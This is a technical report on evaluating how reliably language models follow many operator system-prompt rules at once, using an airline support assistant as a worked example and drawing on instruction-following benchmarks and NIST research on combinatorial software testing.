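# Testing whether a language model obeys many operator rules at once

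## The problem and the terms needed to discuss it

A business that puts a language model in front of its customers usually gives the model standing rules, such as how long a reply may be, which subjects are off limits, and what to ask before discussing a refund. It expects every reply to obey all the rules that apply. Testing whether the model does so is part of instruction-following evaluation, which measures how reliably models carry out written instructions. This testing is difficult because a model can obey each rule nearly always and still break at least one in many of its replies, and because the number of possible combinations of rules doubles with each rule the business adds.

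### Operators, system prompts and rules

The companies that build models have published documents on whose instructions a model should follow. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes the behavior the company wants from its Claude models, uses the word *operator* for the companies and individuals that reach Claude through Anthropic's programming interface, typically to build a product. Users are the people who then talk to the product. Operators often do not watch these conversations as they happen, which is a good part of the reason for testing beforehand. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the equivalent document for OpenAI's models, has *developer* for the same party. (OpenAI revises the text often; OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list later versions from December 2025 and August 2026.)

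An operator states its rules in the *system prompt*, a text that the model receives before the user's messages. Microsoft's *System prompt engineering* also calls it a "system message", "system instruction" or "meta-prompt". Google's *Use system instructions to steer the behavior of a model* compares it to a preamble that applies throughout a conversation. OpenAI reserves "system" messages for text that it adds itself and puts the operator's rules in "developer" messages, but this report calls the operator's standing text the system prompt under either label.

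Both companies generally rank the operator's instructions above the user's and below their own. OpenAI says the assistant "must strive to follow all applicable instructions when producing a response". An instruction stops being applicable if it conflicts with one of higher authority, or if a later message at the same level supersedes it. An operator's ban on bullet lists therefore still applies when a customer asks for a bulleted summary. Anthropic asks Claude to treat an operator much as a new employee treats a manager, and to follow odd instructions when a legitimate business reason is plausible. Its example is an airline whose system prompt forbids any discussion of current weather. A new employee would probably guess that the airline does not want to seem to predict delays.

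This deference has limits. Whatever the operator writes, Claude should by default tell users what it cannot help with and refer them to emergency services when a life is at risk. A tester who fails such a reply for exceeding a word limit is penalizing the model for behavior its developer intends.

System prompts also contain material that nobody could mark right or wrong. The sample prompt in Google Cloud's *Use system instructions* opens by telling the model that it is a friendly and helpful assistant, and a few lines later tells it to answer non-English queries in the language of the query. People can disagree about whether a reply was friendly, but they can more easily check whether it was in the right language. In this report, a *rule* is one requirement on the model's reply that someone can judge kept or broken. Research papers also call it an "instruction" or a "constraint". The *rule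 count*, n, is the number of rules in force in one prompt.

### An airline assistant with twelve rules

Suppose an airline's support assistant must follow twelve rules, three each on format, language, content and procedure. The airline's software gives the assistant the customer's surname and a case number.

| Label | Rule | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | Keep the reply under 120 words | Always |
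| F2 | Use no bullet lists | Always |
| F3 | Close with the case number | Always |
| L1 | Reply in the customer's language | Always |
| L2 | Never say "guarantee" | Always |
| L3 | Use the customer's surname | Always |
| C1 | Give prices with the currency code | The reply states a price |
| C2 | Do not talk about other airlines | Always |
| C3 | Cite the fare rule when refusing a refund | The reply refuses a refund |
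| P1 | Ask for the booking reference first | The customer has not given it |
| P2 | Offer a human agent if the customer mentions an injury | The customer mentions an injury |
| P3 | Give no legal advice | Always |

Eight of the rules apply to every reply. The other four are conditional, and each applies only when the conversation has a certain feature, called its *trigger*. Some triggers rarely occur together. For example, an assistant that refuses a refund should already have the booking reference, so P1 and C3 will seldom apply to the same reply.

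In *AGENTIF*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2025) counted an average of 11.9 constraints per prompt in prompts from 50 real agent applications, so the airline's twelve rules are a typical number, although those prompts averaged 1,723 words and the airline's rules are much shorter. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark for models that serve customers and use software tools, includes a similar airline. Its policy covers payment methods, checked bags, flight changes and cancellations, and some provisions depend on membership tier and cabin class. *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* (2025) reprints part of that policy. The agent must list the details of any booking change and get an explicit yes before making it, and must transfer the customer to a human if and only if the request is outside the agent's powers. According to *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage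 Accuracy* (2025), the policy goes word for word into the system prompt, and an agent that violates any part of it scores zero even when it fulfills the customer's request.

### Why testing each rule alone is not enough

The obvious test checks one rule at a time. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a large test of this kind that OpenAI built from 596 short conversations, each aimed at a single clause of the Model Spec. In one conversation, the developer has told a bot to answer only with a single haiku, and the user asks for three to choose from. A reply passes only if it consists of one haiku. Tests like this find rules that a model misreads or ignores. But an airline that tested twelve rules separately and got good scores on all of them would still not know how often a reply follows all twelve.

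Part of the gap arises because the per-rule success rates multiply. If the model keeps each of twelve rules 98% of the time, and the failures are independent, it keeps all twelve in 0.98¹² of replies, or 78%. At 95% per rule, the figure is 54%. This effect is *accumulation*, and the airline could calculate it from its single-rule scores alone.

Adding rules of any kind can lower the pass rate of each one, which is called a *load effect*. The calculation ignores this effect because it assumes that the model follows a rule as often alongside other rules as it does alone. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) found that the average rate at which 15 models followed a given rule fell from about 71% with one rule to about 41% with eight.

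Particular rules can also interfere with each other. When a customer writes in Spanish, for example, L1 and L2 together make it unclear whether "garantizamos" breaks the ban on "guarantee". This problem doesn't arise when the airline tests either rule alone and in English. Similarly, if a ticket is sold jointly with a partner airline, the fare rule that C3 requires the assistant to cite may name the company that C2 forbids it to discuss. An *interaction* is an extra failure rate tied to a particular combination of rules, beyond the effects of accumulation and load. Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, consider growing tension and conflict between instructions an important factor in why compliance declines as more are added. Vasileva, who screened out incompatible rules beforehand, found that failures were nearly independent.

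### Why testing every combination is impossible

Testing every combination of rules would catch all of this, but the number of combinations quickly becomes too large. Each rule is either in the prompt or out of it, so twelve rules give 2¹² = 4,096 subsets, counting the empty one, and 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 pairs. Thirty rules give 435 pairs, which is still manageable, but 1,073,741,824 subsets. At one reply per second, a single reply for each subset would take 34 years.

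One reply per combination is too few, because the model can answer the same message differently on another run and customers write about many things. With 20 customer messages and five runs of each, even the twelve-rule case requires 409,600 replies.

Rules can be combined in too many ways for researchers to test them all in practice. Vasileva's pool of 36 rule types allows about 1.25 billion ways to choose twelve. Only about 24 million of these are free of contradictions, and the whole study used 4,527 prompts, with between one and twelve rules each. In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) call evaluating every combination computationally impractical and use a sample to estimate results for the untested ones.

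### Two pass rates

Any test of many rules at once produces a grid of verdicts, one for each reply and each rule that applies to it. A *checker*, which may be a program, another model or a person, decides whether the reply kept the rule. There are two usual ways to reduce the grid to one number. Let N be the number of replies, aᵢ the number of rules that apply to reply i, and sᵢ the number of those rules that reply i keeps. Then:

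per-rule pass rate = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) ÷ (a₁ + a₂ + … + a_N)

all-rules pass rate = (number of replies with sᵢ = aᵢ) ÷ N

The *per-rule pass rate* is the share of all rule checks that pass, so a reply can earn partial credit. The *all-rules pass rate* is the share of replies that break no applicable rule. A conditional rule counts toward neither rate when its condition isn't met, and Qi and colleagues handle it the same way. Otherwise, if a rule said that refusals must cite the relevant fare rule, a reply about seat changes that refused nothing would earn credit for following it.

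Five replies from the airline's assistant might come out like this:

| Reply | Customer's message | Rules that apply | Rules kept | Rule broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wants another seat, gives no booking reference | 9 | 9 | None |
| 2 | Gives the reference, asks what an extra bag costs | 9 | 8 | C1: "45" with no currency |
| 3 | Gives the reference, wants a refund the fare excludes | 9 | 8 | F1: 131 words |
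| 4 | As reply 3, and mentions a burn from spilled coffee | 10 | 10 | None |
| 5 | Gives the reference, asks in Spanish what rebooking costs | 9 | 8 | F3: no case number |

The per-rule pass rate is 43/46, or 93%. The all-rules pass rate is 2/5, or 40%. If all three breaches had occurred in the same reply, the per-rule rate would be unchanged and the all-rules rate would be 80%.

The per-rule rate alone therefore doesn't determine the all-rules rate. Suppose twelve rules apply to every reply and the per-rule rate is 95%. The average reply then contains 0.6 breaches. If no reply contains more than one breach, 60% of replies break a rule and the all-rules rate is 40%. If every reply that breaks one rule breaks all twelve, only 5% of replies break a rule and the all-rules rate is 95%. The all-rules rate could be anywhere between 40% and 95%, and the 54% calculated earlier is its value when failures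 are independent and equally likely for every rule.

Papers use different names for the per-rule and all-rules rates, and the names are easy to confuse. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, call the per-rule rate "instruction-level accuracy" and the all-rules rate "prompt-level accuracy", and Harada and colleagues follow them. Qi and colleagues use "instruction" for the entire prompt, so their "instruction success rate" is the all-rules rate, and they call the per-rule rate the "constraint success rate". Vasileva calls the per-rule rate "marginal" and the all-rules rate "strict".

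### From three rules to hundreds

IFEval, the benchmark that Zhou and colleagues introduced, has 541 prompts, each with only one to three instructions. These come from a list of 25 types that a program can check, such as a minimum word count or a ban on commas. Kutomanov (2026) traces the later benchmarks in *Instruction Capacity*. FollowBench added constraints one at a time up to five, and in 2024 Multi-IF carried earlier instructions over into later turns of a dialogue. Harada and colleagues reached ten instructions in 2025. The same year, *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* introduced IFScale, which goes up to 500 instructions. At 500, the best of 20 models followed 68%. But each of the 500 instructions is to include a certain keyword in a business report, while an operator's rules are fewer and far more varied. Work from 2026 comes closer to deployment, with 10 to 160 program-checked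 rules placed in either the system prompt or the user's message.

### Three purposes that need different tests

Most of these benchmarks exist to compare models. An operator often has a different question, and a benchmark designed for one question can give a misleading answer to another.

An airline about to launch its assistant wants to know how often its chosen prompt and model will produce a reply that breaks a rule. To find out, it can keep all twelve rules in the prompt on every run and vary only the customer's side. The test messages should resemble real traffic, with enough injuries and hopeless refund requests to set off the rare triggers. The all-rules pass rate then measures how often replies avoid breaking any rule. The airline will deploy only one of the 4,096 subsets of rules, so it doesn't need to test the others. The prompt's four conditional rules allow at most 2⁴ = 16 combinations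 of triggers, and a test can include every one that could occur.

A test for comparing models needs to be fair more than it needs to be realistic. Every model receives the same prompts, and the rules may be artificial so long as the checker is reliable. Harada and colleagues kept the writing task the same while raising the number of instructions from one to ten, so that nobody could mistake the effect of a harder task for the effect of more rules. The absolute scores matter less. Guo and Wolfe report results from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking but warn against taking the figures too seriously, since they do not reflect how important each case is or how often it comes up in real use. They find comparing models' scores more informative. The model that scores best may well be the right one for the airline to try, but the airline still has to measure its own failure rate.

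Finding faulty combinations requires leaving some rules out. If all twelve are always present, L2 could be breached often because of its wording, the load of eleven other rules, or L1 in particular, and the results would look the same. Dropping L1 from some prompts and other rules from others makes it possible to tell these explanations apart. The airline will never deploy most of these prompts, so their average pass rate doesn't show how well its customers will be served. The aim is to vary the combinations as much as possible. Vasileva's study used changing sets drawn from the 36 rule types and measured how strongly the failures of two rules were associated for 601 of the 630 possible pairs. The rules in the other 29 pairs appeared together too rarely to judge.

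## Turning an operator's rules into a list that can be tested

Operators often run several rules together in a system prompt, word them loosely and mix them with background information. A tester has to turn this text into a list of single rules, each with a definition of what breaks it and a note of when it applies. The tester can then decide what to vary and make sure that one reply could follow all the rules at once.

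### Writing the list

The tester first has to find the standing rules. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), a study of instructions that disappear when software condenses a long conversation, gives a criterion the tester can use. An instruction is standing if it would also govern the reply to a later request on a different subject. The study also excludes background facts. For the airline, "Use the customer's surname" is therefore a standing rule, but a note that the winter timetable has begun is not.

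Compound rules then need to be split. Suppose the airline's prompt originally said, "Keep replies under 120 words, without bullet lists, and close with the case number." If this were a single entry, a reply that broke any part of it would fail, and the results wouldn't show which part it broke. Splitting the rule gives F1, F2 and F3.

Splitting also changes the per-rule pass rate. If nine rules apply to a reply and its only fault is its length, it passes eight of them, or 89%. If F1, F2 and F3 are merged into one entry, it passes six of seven, or 86%. Either way, the reply fails the all-rules test. Two testers who split the same prompt differently can therefore compare their all-rules rates but not their per-rule rates.

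*PromptPex* (Sharma, de Halleux and colleagues, 2025) automates much of this work. It uses a language model to extract a list of separate, checkable output rules from a finished prompt, along with a description of the inputs the prompt expects. The developer can then compare the list with the prompt's intended meaning.

Even a short rule can be ambiguous about what counts as a breach. One of the prompts that Sharma and colleagues tested asks for the part of speech of a word and says, "Return only the part of speech tag." Some replies gave the tag and then explained the reasoning behind it. The model could have taken the rule to mean "the tag, as opposed to the full name of the part of speech", which would allow an explanation. Several of the airline's rules are similarly ambiguous, and the table gives one possible reading of each.

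| Rule | Open question | A reply breaks the rule if |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | Does the case number count toward the length? | It has 120 words or more in total |
| F3 | May a farewell come after the case number? | Anything follows the case number |
| L2 | What about "guaranteed", or other languages? | It contains any form of the word, or its equivalent in the language of the reply |
| C2 | What about a partner that operates the flight? | It mentions any airline that is not on the customer's ticket |
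| P1 | Before what must the assistant ask? | It deals with the booking before asking for the reference |
| P3 | May the assistant explain the airline's own compensation policy? | It says what the law entitles the customer to, or what legal step to take |

The answer for C2 also removes the clash with C3 over jointly sold tickets. The airline should put such decisions into the system prompt as well as the checker, since the model has no other way to get them. Vasileva did this for word counts by telling the models that anything between two spaces is one word, so "state-of-the-art" counts as one.

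The last step is to mark each rule as always in force or conditional, and to name the trigger of each conditional rule. *Harness-IF* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, allows three verdicts on a rule: pass, fail and not applicable. *Test, then Route* (2026), a study of how models process conditional rules internally, writes them as "if P(x) then A else B", where P is the trigger and A and B are the actions. It found that models judge the condition and choose the action in separable steps, which gives a tester reason to separate them too. If the assistant breaks P2, it may have failed to treat "I scalded my arm" as an injury, or it may have recognized the injury and still not offered an agent. Testing several descriptions of the injury, with the rest of the message unchanged, helps to tell these two failures apart.

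P2 has no "else" part, so offering a human agent to an uninjured customer doesn't break it. Under the τ-bench airline's policy, however, the agent should transfer a customer *if and only if* the request is outside its powers. This rule should be split into two entries with opposite triggers, one requiring the transfer and one forbidding it.

The tester can trigger P1 and P2 at will because they depend on what the customer has written. C1 and C3 are harder to test because they depend on what the assistant writes. If a tester asks what an extra bag costs, the assistant may reply with a link to the price list instead of stating a price, and then C1 doesn't apply. A model that avoids stating prices may never be tested on C1, so the tester should count how often each conditional rule applied.

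In longer conversations, the airline also has to decide how long a triggered rule applies. After a customer mentions an injury, the assistant might have to offer a human agent once, or in every reply until the customer answers. A checker built for the wrong version will record breaches the airline doesn't care about.

### Choosing what to vary

The *factors* of a test are the things the tester deliberately varies, and each has two or more settings. In research on the effect of rule count, the factors are usually the rules, each of which is on or off, so the airline's twelve rules would give twelve factors. The rest of the prompt should stay the same. Elder and colleagues wrote prompts with ten rules, then removed rules at random to make versions with eight, six, four and two, so that each query appears at every rule count.

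When the airline tests its finished prompt, only the conversation varies. It might choose these factors:

| Factor | Settings |
|---|---|
| Price | Customer asks for one, or does not |
| Refund | Customer wants one that the fare excludes, or does not |
| Booking reference | Given, or missing |
| Injury | Mentioned, or not |
| Request for something a rule forbids | Made, or not |
| Language | English, Spanish or German |
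| Reply tested | First, fourth or eighth |

The first four trigger the conditional rules, directly or indirectly. The fifth comes from *OctoBench* (2026), another benchmark for coding agents. *OctoBench* collects rules that agents are known to break, puts them in a system prompt, and pairs them with user requests that pressure the agent to break them. For the airline, the customer might ask for a bulleted summary or demand a guarantee.

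The number of turns matters because models can lose track of rules as a conversation goes on. In *StateWise* (2026), the small model Llama-3.1-8B followed 89% of the rules in force at the first turn and 65% of those in force at the eighth. The rules changed during the conversation, so its length may not explain the whole drop, and a larger model may do better. An airline that tests only first replies wouldn't find out whether its own model follows fewer rules in later turns.

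These seven factors give 2⁵ × 3² = 288 kinds of conversation, compared with 4,096 subsets of rules. The tester shouldn't delete a conversation just because two rules can't both apply to the reply. For example, a customer may demand a refund that can't be granted, without giving a booking reference. Only P1 should apply to the reply, but the conversation tests whether the assistant refuses too early.

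### Rules that cannot all be kept

If no reply could follow all the rules, the all-rules pass rate is zero however good the model is. Elder and colleagues call two contradictory rules a *hard conflict*, such as requiring the word "confidential" and also banning it. A *soft conflict* is a pair of rules that are difficult but possible to follow together, such as writing at least 300 words and not repeating any. They estimate how severe soft conflicts are by testing rules two at a time.

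A set of three or more rules can also be impossible to satisfy even when every pair in it is compatible. In an example from Vasileva, a reply must have exactly 50 words, exactly six sentences, and at least ten words in each sentence. A reply can satisfy any two of these rules, but not all three, because six sentences of at least ten words need at least 60 words.

The same could happen to the airline. Suppose its lawyers want C3 to quote the fare rule in full, which takes 80 words, and want P2 to include a 50-word notice about injuries. Each text fits under the 120-word limit, and they don't contradict each other. The model can't follow all three rules only when an injured customer asks for a refund that the fare excludes, because the reply then needs at least 130 words. Checking all 66 pairs of rules wouldn't reveal this conflict, and there are 220 groups of three to check.

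The tester can narrow the search for conflicts by noting which features of the reply each rule restricts, such as its length or last line, and looking closely at rules that restrict the same feature. Writing a sample reply by hand is more conclusive, because one reply that follows every applicable rule proves that those rules are compatible, however many there are. The airline needs at most 16 such replies for a given language, one for each combination of triggers, although a long fare rule or an unusual ticket could still cause a conflict later.

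### How benchmarks select compatible rules

Researchers who generate thousands of prompts can't write a sample reply for each, so they program the selection. ScaledIF, the benchmark that Elder and colleagues built, starts with 26 types of rule and assembles a set of ten for each query as follows:

1. Draw a rule type at random from those not yet drawn.
2. Work out what limits the rules already in the set place on its details, such as a number of words or a list of keywords.
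3. Choose details within those limits and add the rule. If no details would work, discard the rule.
4. Repeat until the set has ten rules.

If the set already asks for three paragraphs, for instance, a later rule can't limit the reply to fewer than 30 words, because the program allows ten words for each paragraph. If one rule requires certain keywords, a later ban on keywords must use different ones. Almost all of these limits concern pairs. The one exception covers the number of words, the number of sentences and the length of sentences, where the program requires:

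words ≥ (sentences + 3) × (words per sentence + 3)

With five sentences of ten words, the word count must be at least 8 × 13 = 104, which leaves a large margin. Other groups of three rules remain unchecked. Elder and colleagues acknowledge that their pairwise measure of soft conflict misses difficulties that arise only among three or more rules.

Harada and colleagues instead removed troublesome rules at the start, cutting IFEval's 25 rule types to 15 for their benchmark ManyIFEval. They dropped types that are hard to combine with others, such as specifying the output language, repeating the prompt or giving two different responses. They also dropped types that models rarely followed even alone, such as specifying the first word of a given paragraph. They then identified the remaining conflicts, such as between uppercase and lowercase, and had a program choose only compatible rules for each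 prompt.

Vasileva kept 36 types in Constraint Saturation Evaluation. The program draws a set of rules, rejects it if they are incompatible, and draws another. It blocks certain pairs outright and checks the specific values in others, so that a ban on the letter "v" can't accompany a required word that contains it. It also rejects the 50-word example above.

| Rules per set | Possible sets | Share rejected | Compatible sets |
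|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 58,905 | 32% | 40,000 |
| 6 | 1.9 million | 61% | 751,000 |
| 8 | 30 million | 82% | 5.3 million |
| 10 | 254 million | 94% | 16 million |
| 12 | 1.25 billion | 98% | 24 million |

The rejection rate rises so steeply because the number of pairs of rules does. Four rules contain 6 pairs and twelve contain 66. If each pair had a 6.2% chance of clashing, independently of the others, 32% of four-rule sets and 99% of twelve-rule sets would contain a clash. These figures are close to what Vasileva found.

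An operator's rules probably clash much less often than these artificial writing rules. But even if only one pair in 200 clashed, a prompt with twelve rules would have a 28% chance of containing a clash, and one with thirty rules would have an 89% chance. Operators should therefore repeat the compatibility check each time they add rules.

### The bias that screening leaves

Measuring the effect of rule count requires screening out impossible sets, because they are more common among larger sets and would account for some of the failures there. But screening leaves only sets whose rules combine easily. At twelve rules, Vasileva's prompts represent the most compatible 2% of possible sets. Rule types that conflict with many others appear less often as the sets grow, so the mix of rules changes along with their number.

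Vasileva checked whether this mix could explain the fall in pass rates. The average difficulty of the rules, measured by how often models followed each one alone, didn't differ significantly between rule counts. Pass rates for sets of easy, medium and hard rules all fell to about the same low level by five or six rules. This is good evidence that the larger sets didn't contain harder rules. It doesn't show how models would handle rules that are easy alone but hard to follow together, and screening probably removes many of those.

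ManyIFEval is also biased because Harada and colleagues removed some rules for being too hard. Of the 15 that remained, GPT-4o followed nine at least 95% of the time when given each one alone. An operator can't drop a rule just because models are bad at following it. ManyIFEval and ScaledIF also exclude the rule about the language of the reply, which is the airline's L1. Neither ManyIFEval nor Constraint Saturation Evaluation includes conditional rules, which make up a third of the airline's list. These benchmarks may therefore underestimate how often models fail an unscreened set of rules, and they are weak evidence that interactions between an operator's rules are rare. But an airline's rules could also be easier than a benchmark's, since a support assistant doesn't need to follow rules such as avoiding the letter "e".

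### What models do with impossible rules

An operator who misses a contradiction can't rely on the model to report it. For *ConInstruct* (2025), He, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o add six types of requirement, such as length, format and tone, to each of 100 writing tasks. GPT-4o then wrote further requirements that contradicted the existing ones, and human annotators corrected the results. This produced 864 prompts with a single conflict, plus others with up to six.

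When He and colleagues asked models directly whether a prompt contained a conflict, the best did well. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 91.5% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 87.3% on a score that combines how many of the conflicts a model finds with how many of the conflicts it reports are real. But when the models were given the same prompts as tasks, they seldom mentioned the conflict. With one or two conflicts in the prompt, GPT-4o answered without comment in 97.5% of cases. Claude 4.5 Sonnet pointed out the conflict in 45%, and usually asked the user which requirement to follow. These models are all more than a year old, and newer ones may behave differently.

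Telling models to look for conflicts helped but caused false alarms. With this instruction, GPT-4o asked for clarification on 96% of prompts with a conflict and 40% of prompts without one. Across the four models tested this way, the false alarm rate ranged from 22% to 53%. Putting the instruction in the airline's system prompt would be a mistake, especially since customers didn't write the rules and can't say which one the airline prefers. Asking a model to check the rules before launch makes more sense, because a false alarm then takes up only a few minutes of an employee's time.

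A model that answers without comment has to break one of the conflicting rules. He and colleagues varied the order of the requirements in three types of conflict, and models were more likely to follow whichever came later. Vasileva tested the same choice with 444 impossible prompts (an appendix gives the number as 57). When a prompt banned a letter and required words containing it, models included the words in 73% to 100% of cases and obeyed the ban in 0% to 7%. Adding two to six compatible rules around the contradiction hardly changed this preference. To an operator, this would look like an ordinary weakness in following one rule. If a model breaks a rule almost every time within the full prompt, but rarely when the rule is tested alone, it is worth checking whether the rule contradicts another before rewriting it.

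Impossible prompts also test whether the checkers pass replies they should fail. If a reply passes every rule on such a prompt, either a checker has made that mistake or the prompt wasn't impossible. Vasileva reports no such passes by any of the 15 models and calls the checkers "airtight", but a checker that wrongly failed every reply would produce the same result. To find wrongful failures, a tester also needs replies known to be correct, such as the handwritten samples.

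Pairs of rules listed as contradictory also need checking, to confirm that no reply can satisfy both. Vasileva's list pairs a rule that sentences get steadily longer, or steadily shorter, with a rule that short and long sentences alternate. An audit found six replies that satisfied both by containing only two sentences.

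## How many conditions it takes to trigger a software failure

Even after choosing its factors, an operator usually has too many combinations to try, a problem software testers have long faced. A device with 20 inputs and ten settings for each has 10²⁰ possible combinations, and testers can usually afford to run only a few hundred. A small set of tests can still include every combination that could cause a failure if each failure depends on only two or three inputs, whatever the settings of the rest, but it would be almost useless if every failure depended on all 20. In 1999 researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began studying records of real failures to see how many conditions it took to trigger each one.

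### Counting conditions

*Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) defines the *failure-triggering fault interaction number* as the number of conditions required to trigger a failure. If a microwave oven fails when its power is on "High" and its timer is at 20 minutes, the number is two. *Advanced Combinatorial Test Methods for System Reliability* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010) describes a recalled ventilator that could fail when its altitude setting was 0 meters and its flow was below 2.2 liters per minute, but not under either condition alone.

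The number of conditions depends on what the tester varies. In the earlier example, the texts for C3 and P2 together exceed the word limit in F1. With all twelve rules in the prompt, the failure requires three conditions: the customer has given the booking reference, mentions an injury and wants a refund that the fare excludes. If the tester also switches rules on and off, the number rises to six, because F1, C3 and P2 must each be in the prompt.

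### The failure records

The earliest NIST study covered 15 years of medical device recalls. Of 342 recalls of software-controlled devices, only 109 had reports detailed enough to count the conditions that triggered the failure. Testing all pairs of settings, known as *pairwise testing*, could have detected 97% of these flaws. Only three flaws needed more than two conditions, and the most complex needed four: a demand dose administered, 31 days elapsed, an unchanged pump time and a charged battery (Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues, 2009, *Combinatorial Software Testing*).

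Kuhn and Reilly read reports of 194 bugs in the Mozilla web browser and 171 in the Apache web server for *An Investigation of the Applicability of Design of Experiments to Software Testing* (2002). One or two conditions were enough to trigger over 70% of the bugs in each program, and no bug needed more than six. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo then analyzed 329 error reports from the development of a NASA system that manages scientific data.

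A NIST guide, *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), combines these results with two other sets, one from network security software and one from part of an aircraft collision avoidance system in which researchers had planted faults. The table gives the percentage of failures that needed no more than the stated number of conditions.

| System | 1 condition | Up to 2 | Up to 3 | Up to 4 | Up to 5 | Up to 6 |
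|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Browser | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Server | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
| NASA system | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Network security | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Collision avoidance (planted faults) | Not reported | 53 | 74 | 89 | 100 | 100 |

The share of failures that needed only one condition varies most between systems, from 17% to 68%. The share that needed at most two still ranges from 53% to 97%. The guide gives separate figures for 3,045 denial-of-service vulnerabilities because they are all one kind of failure. One condition was enough to trigger 93% of them, and none needed more than three.

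Later studies have not found a failure that needs more than six conditions, including SBA Research (2019), which added the MySQL database and the NeoKylin operating system, among others. Ratliff, Kuhn and colleagues (2016) compared types of bug and found that bugs that are hard to reproduce because they depend partly on indirect factors tend to need more conditions. Testers can find these bugs only if the indirect factors are present during the test. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls the pattern the *interaction rule*: one or two factors cause most failures, three or more cause progressively fewer, and all or nearly all failures involve at most six.

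### How many bugs pairwise tests caught

*Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner* (Smith, Feather and Muscettola, 2000) reports how many bugs the team's pairwise tests caught, but not how many conditions it took to trigger each one. The planner was an AI program that made plans for NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft without a human checking them. The team chose 20 parameters and a few values for each. They wrote 126 tests that together covered all pairs of these values, and 119 that each changed a single value from a baseline known to work.

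Together these tests caught 74 of the 84 known bugs (88%) that made the planner produce an incorrect plan or fail to produce one in time, but only 55 of the 109 known bugs in the planner's engine and interfaces. Tests that changed single values caught 104 bugs of all types, and the pairwise tests caught 25 more.

Some of the bugs these tests missed may have needed only one or two conditions. The team had chosen many of the values by intuition, and a pairwise test can't catch a bug that appears only at a value nobody included. But at least one missed bug involved three parameters: the time needed to start the engine, the time until the next navigation window, and the duration of a turn.

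### Why a few conditions are usually enough

A program decides what to do at branches, such as "if the pressure is below 10". Faulty code inside two nested branches runs only when both conditions hold. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* suggests that failures need few conditions because branches involve few variables. Of 7,685 branching expressions in avionics software, 74% involved one variable and 98% involved at most three, although one involved 19. *Estimating t-way Fault Profile Evolution During Testing* (Kacker and Kuhn, 2016) presents a model based on the distribution of branch conditions and the share of combinations that testing exercises, and this model closely reproduced the recorded pattern of failures.

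This explanation applies only loosely to a system prompt. A model may judge a rule's trigger and choose its action in separate steps, but no programmer wrote those steps as branches that each test one or two variables. The software records are therefore a reason to look for language model failures that take only a few conditions to trigger, but they don't show that most failures will be of this kind.

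### From few conditions to few tests

If no failure in a system needs more than t conditions, a set of tests that includes every combination of settings of any t factors will trigger every failure. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo call this "pseudoexhaustive" testing. It is feasible because each test covers many combinations at once. For example, a prompt that includes some of the airline's twelve rules and leaves out the others tests one setting of each of the 66 pairs of rules. For the device with 20 inputs, 180 tests can cover every combination of settings of any two inputs, and roughly 20,000 can cover every combination for any four. With ten on/off factors, 13 tests cover every combination of settings of any three, while testing all combinations of the ten takes 1,024.

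The argument holds only if each factor has a small number of distinct settings. When a factor has too many values to list, testers divide them into classes and assume that the software treats every value in a class alike. Similarly, an airline that tests a model with one message mentioning an injury assumes that the model would handle every other mention of an injury the same way.

The method also requires that the software's behavior not depend on complex sequences of events. Kuhn and Reilly doubt that it would work for most software whose tests depend on the order of events. A conversation is such a sequence, since the assistant's fourth reply depends on everything before it. The airline's "Reply tested" factor varies the length of the conversation but not the order in which the customer mentions a refund, a price and an injury.

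The tester also needs to know t, the largest number of conditions it takes to trigger a failure. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo accept that nobody can know t in advance for a particular system, and propose estimating it from a long history of failures in similar systems. For conventional software, they suggest testing combinations of four to six conditions. A tester can't use records of browser bugs to estimate t for an airline's system prompt.

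### How reliable the counts are

The researchers counted conditions from reports that other people had written for other purposes. They had to leave out 233 of the 342 medical recalls, and if complicated failures are harder to describe, the 97% is too high. Kuhn and Reilly note that server reports often listed configuration settings, some of which may have been irrelevant, which would inflate the count, while a browser report might name as the cause a single function that itself set several conditions, which would reduce it.

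Researchers can count the conditions behind even a famous failure in different ways. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo attribute the Mars Pathfinder's failure to "a complex series of events". *Advanced Combinatorial Test Methods for System Reliability* lists two conditions for the same failure: the spacecraft was collecting a particular type of data, and its intermediate-priority tasks exceeded a certain load.

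A more serious objection is that bug reports can't include failures nobody has triggered, and failures that need many conditions are the least likely to happen by chance. If this explained the pattern, failures in products already in use should need more conditions than failures in software still in development, because earlier testing would have removed the simple bugs. The evidence is mixed. The medical devices were in use and had the simplest failures in the table, except that the NASA system had a slightly higher share of failures needing only one condition. But the network security products were also in use, and only 17% of their failures needed a single condition. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* suggests that the remaining failures may need more conditions as testing removes the easy ones. An airline that has already fixed its simplest rule failures should expect the same.

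Researchers can avoid the problem of undiscovered failures by planting faults, but the result then depends on which faults they plant. In the collision avoidance system, testing all pairs would have exposed only 53% of the planted faults, so the choice of faults did not make pairwise testing look better than it is. Comparisons with exhaustive testing are stronger evidence, but they are possible only when the system, or the part under test, is small enough to test exhaustively. NIST reports that in multiple studies, tests covering all combinations of four to six factors detected every fault that exhaustive testing did.

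Four of the five studies behind the table also share a co-author, Kuhn, according to his *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*. The fifth is Bell's 2006 dissertation on network security, in which more of the failures needed several conditions, but none needed more than five.

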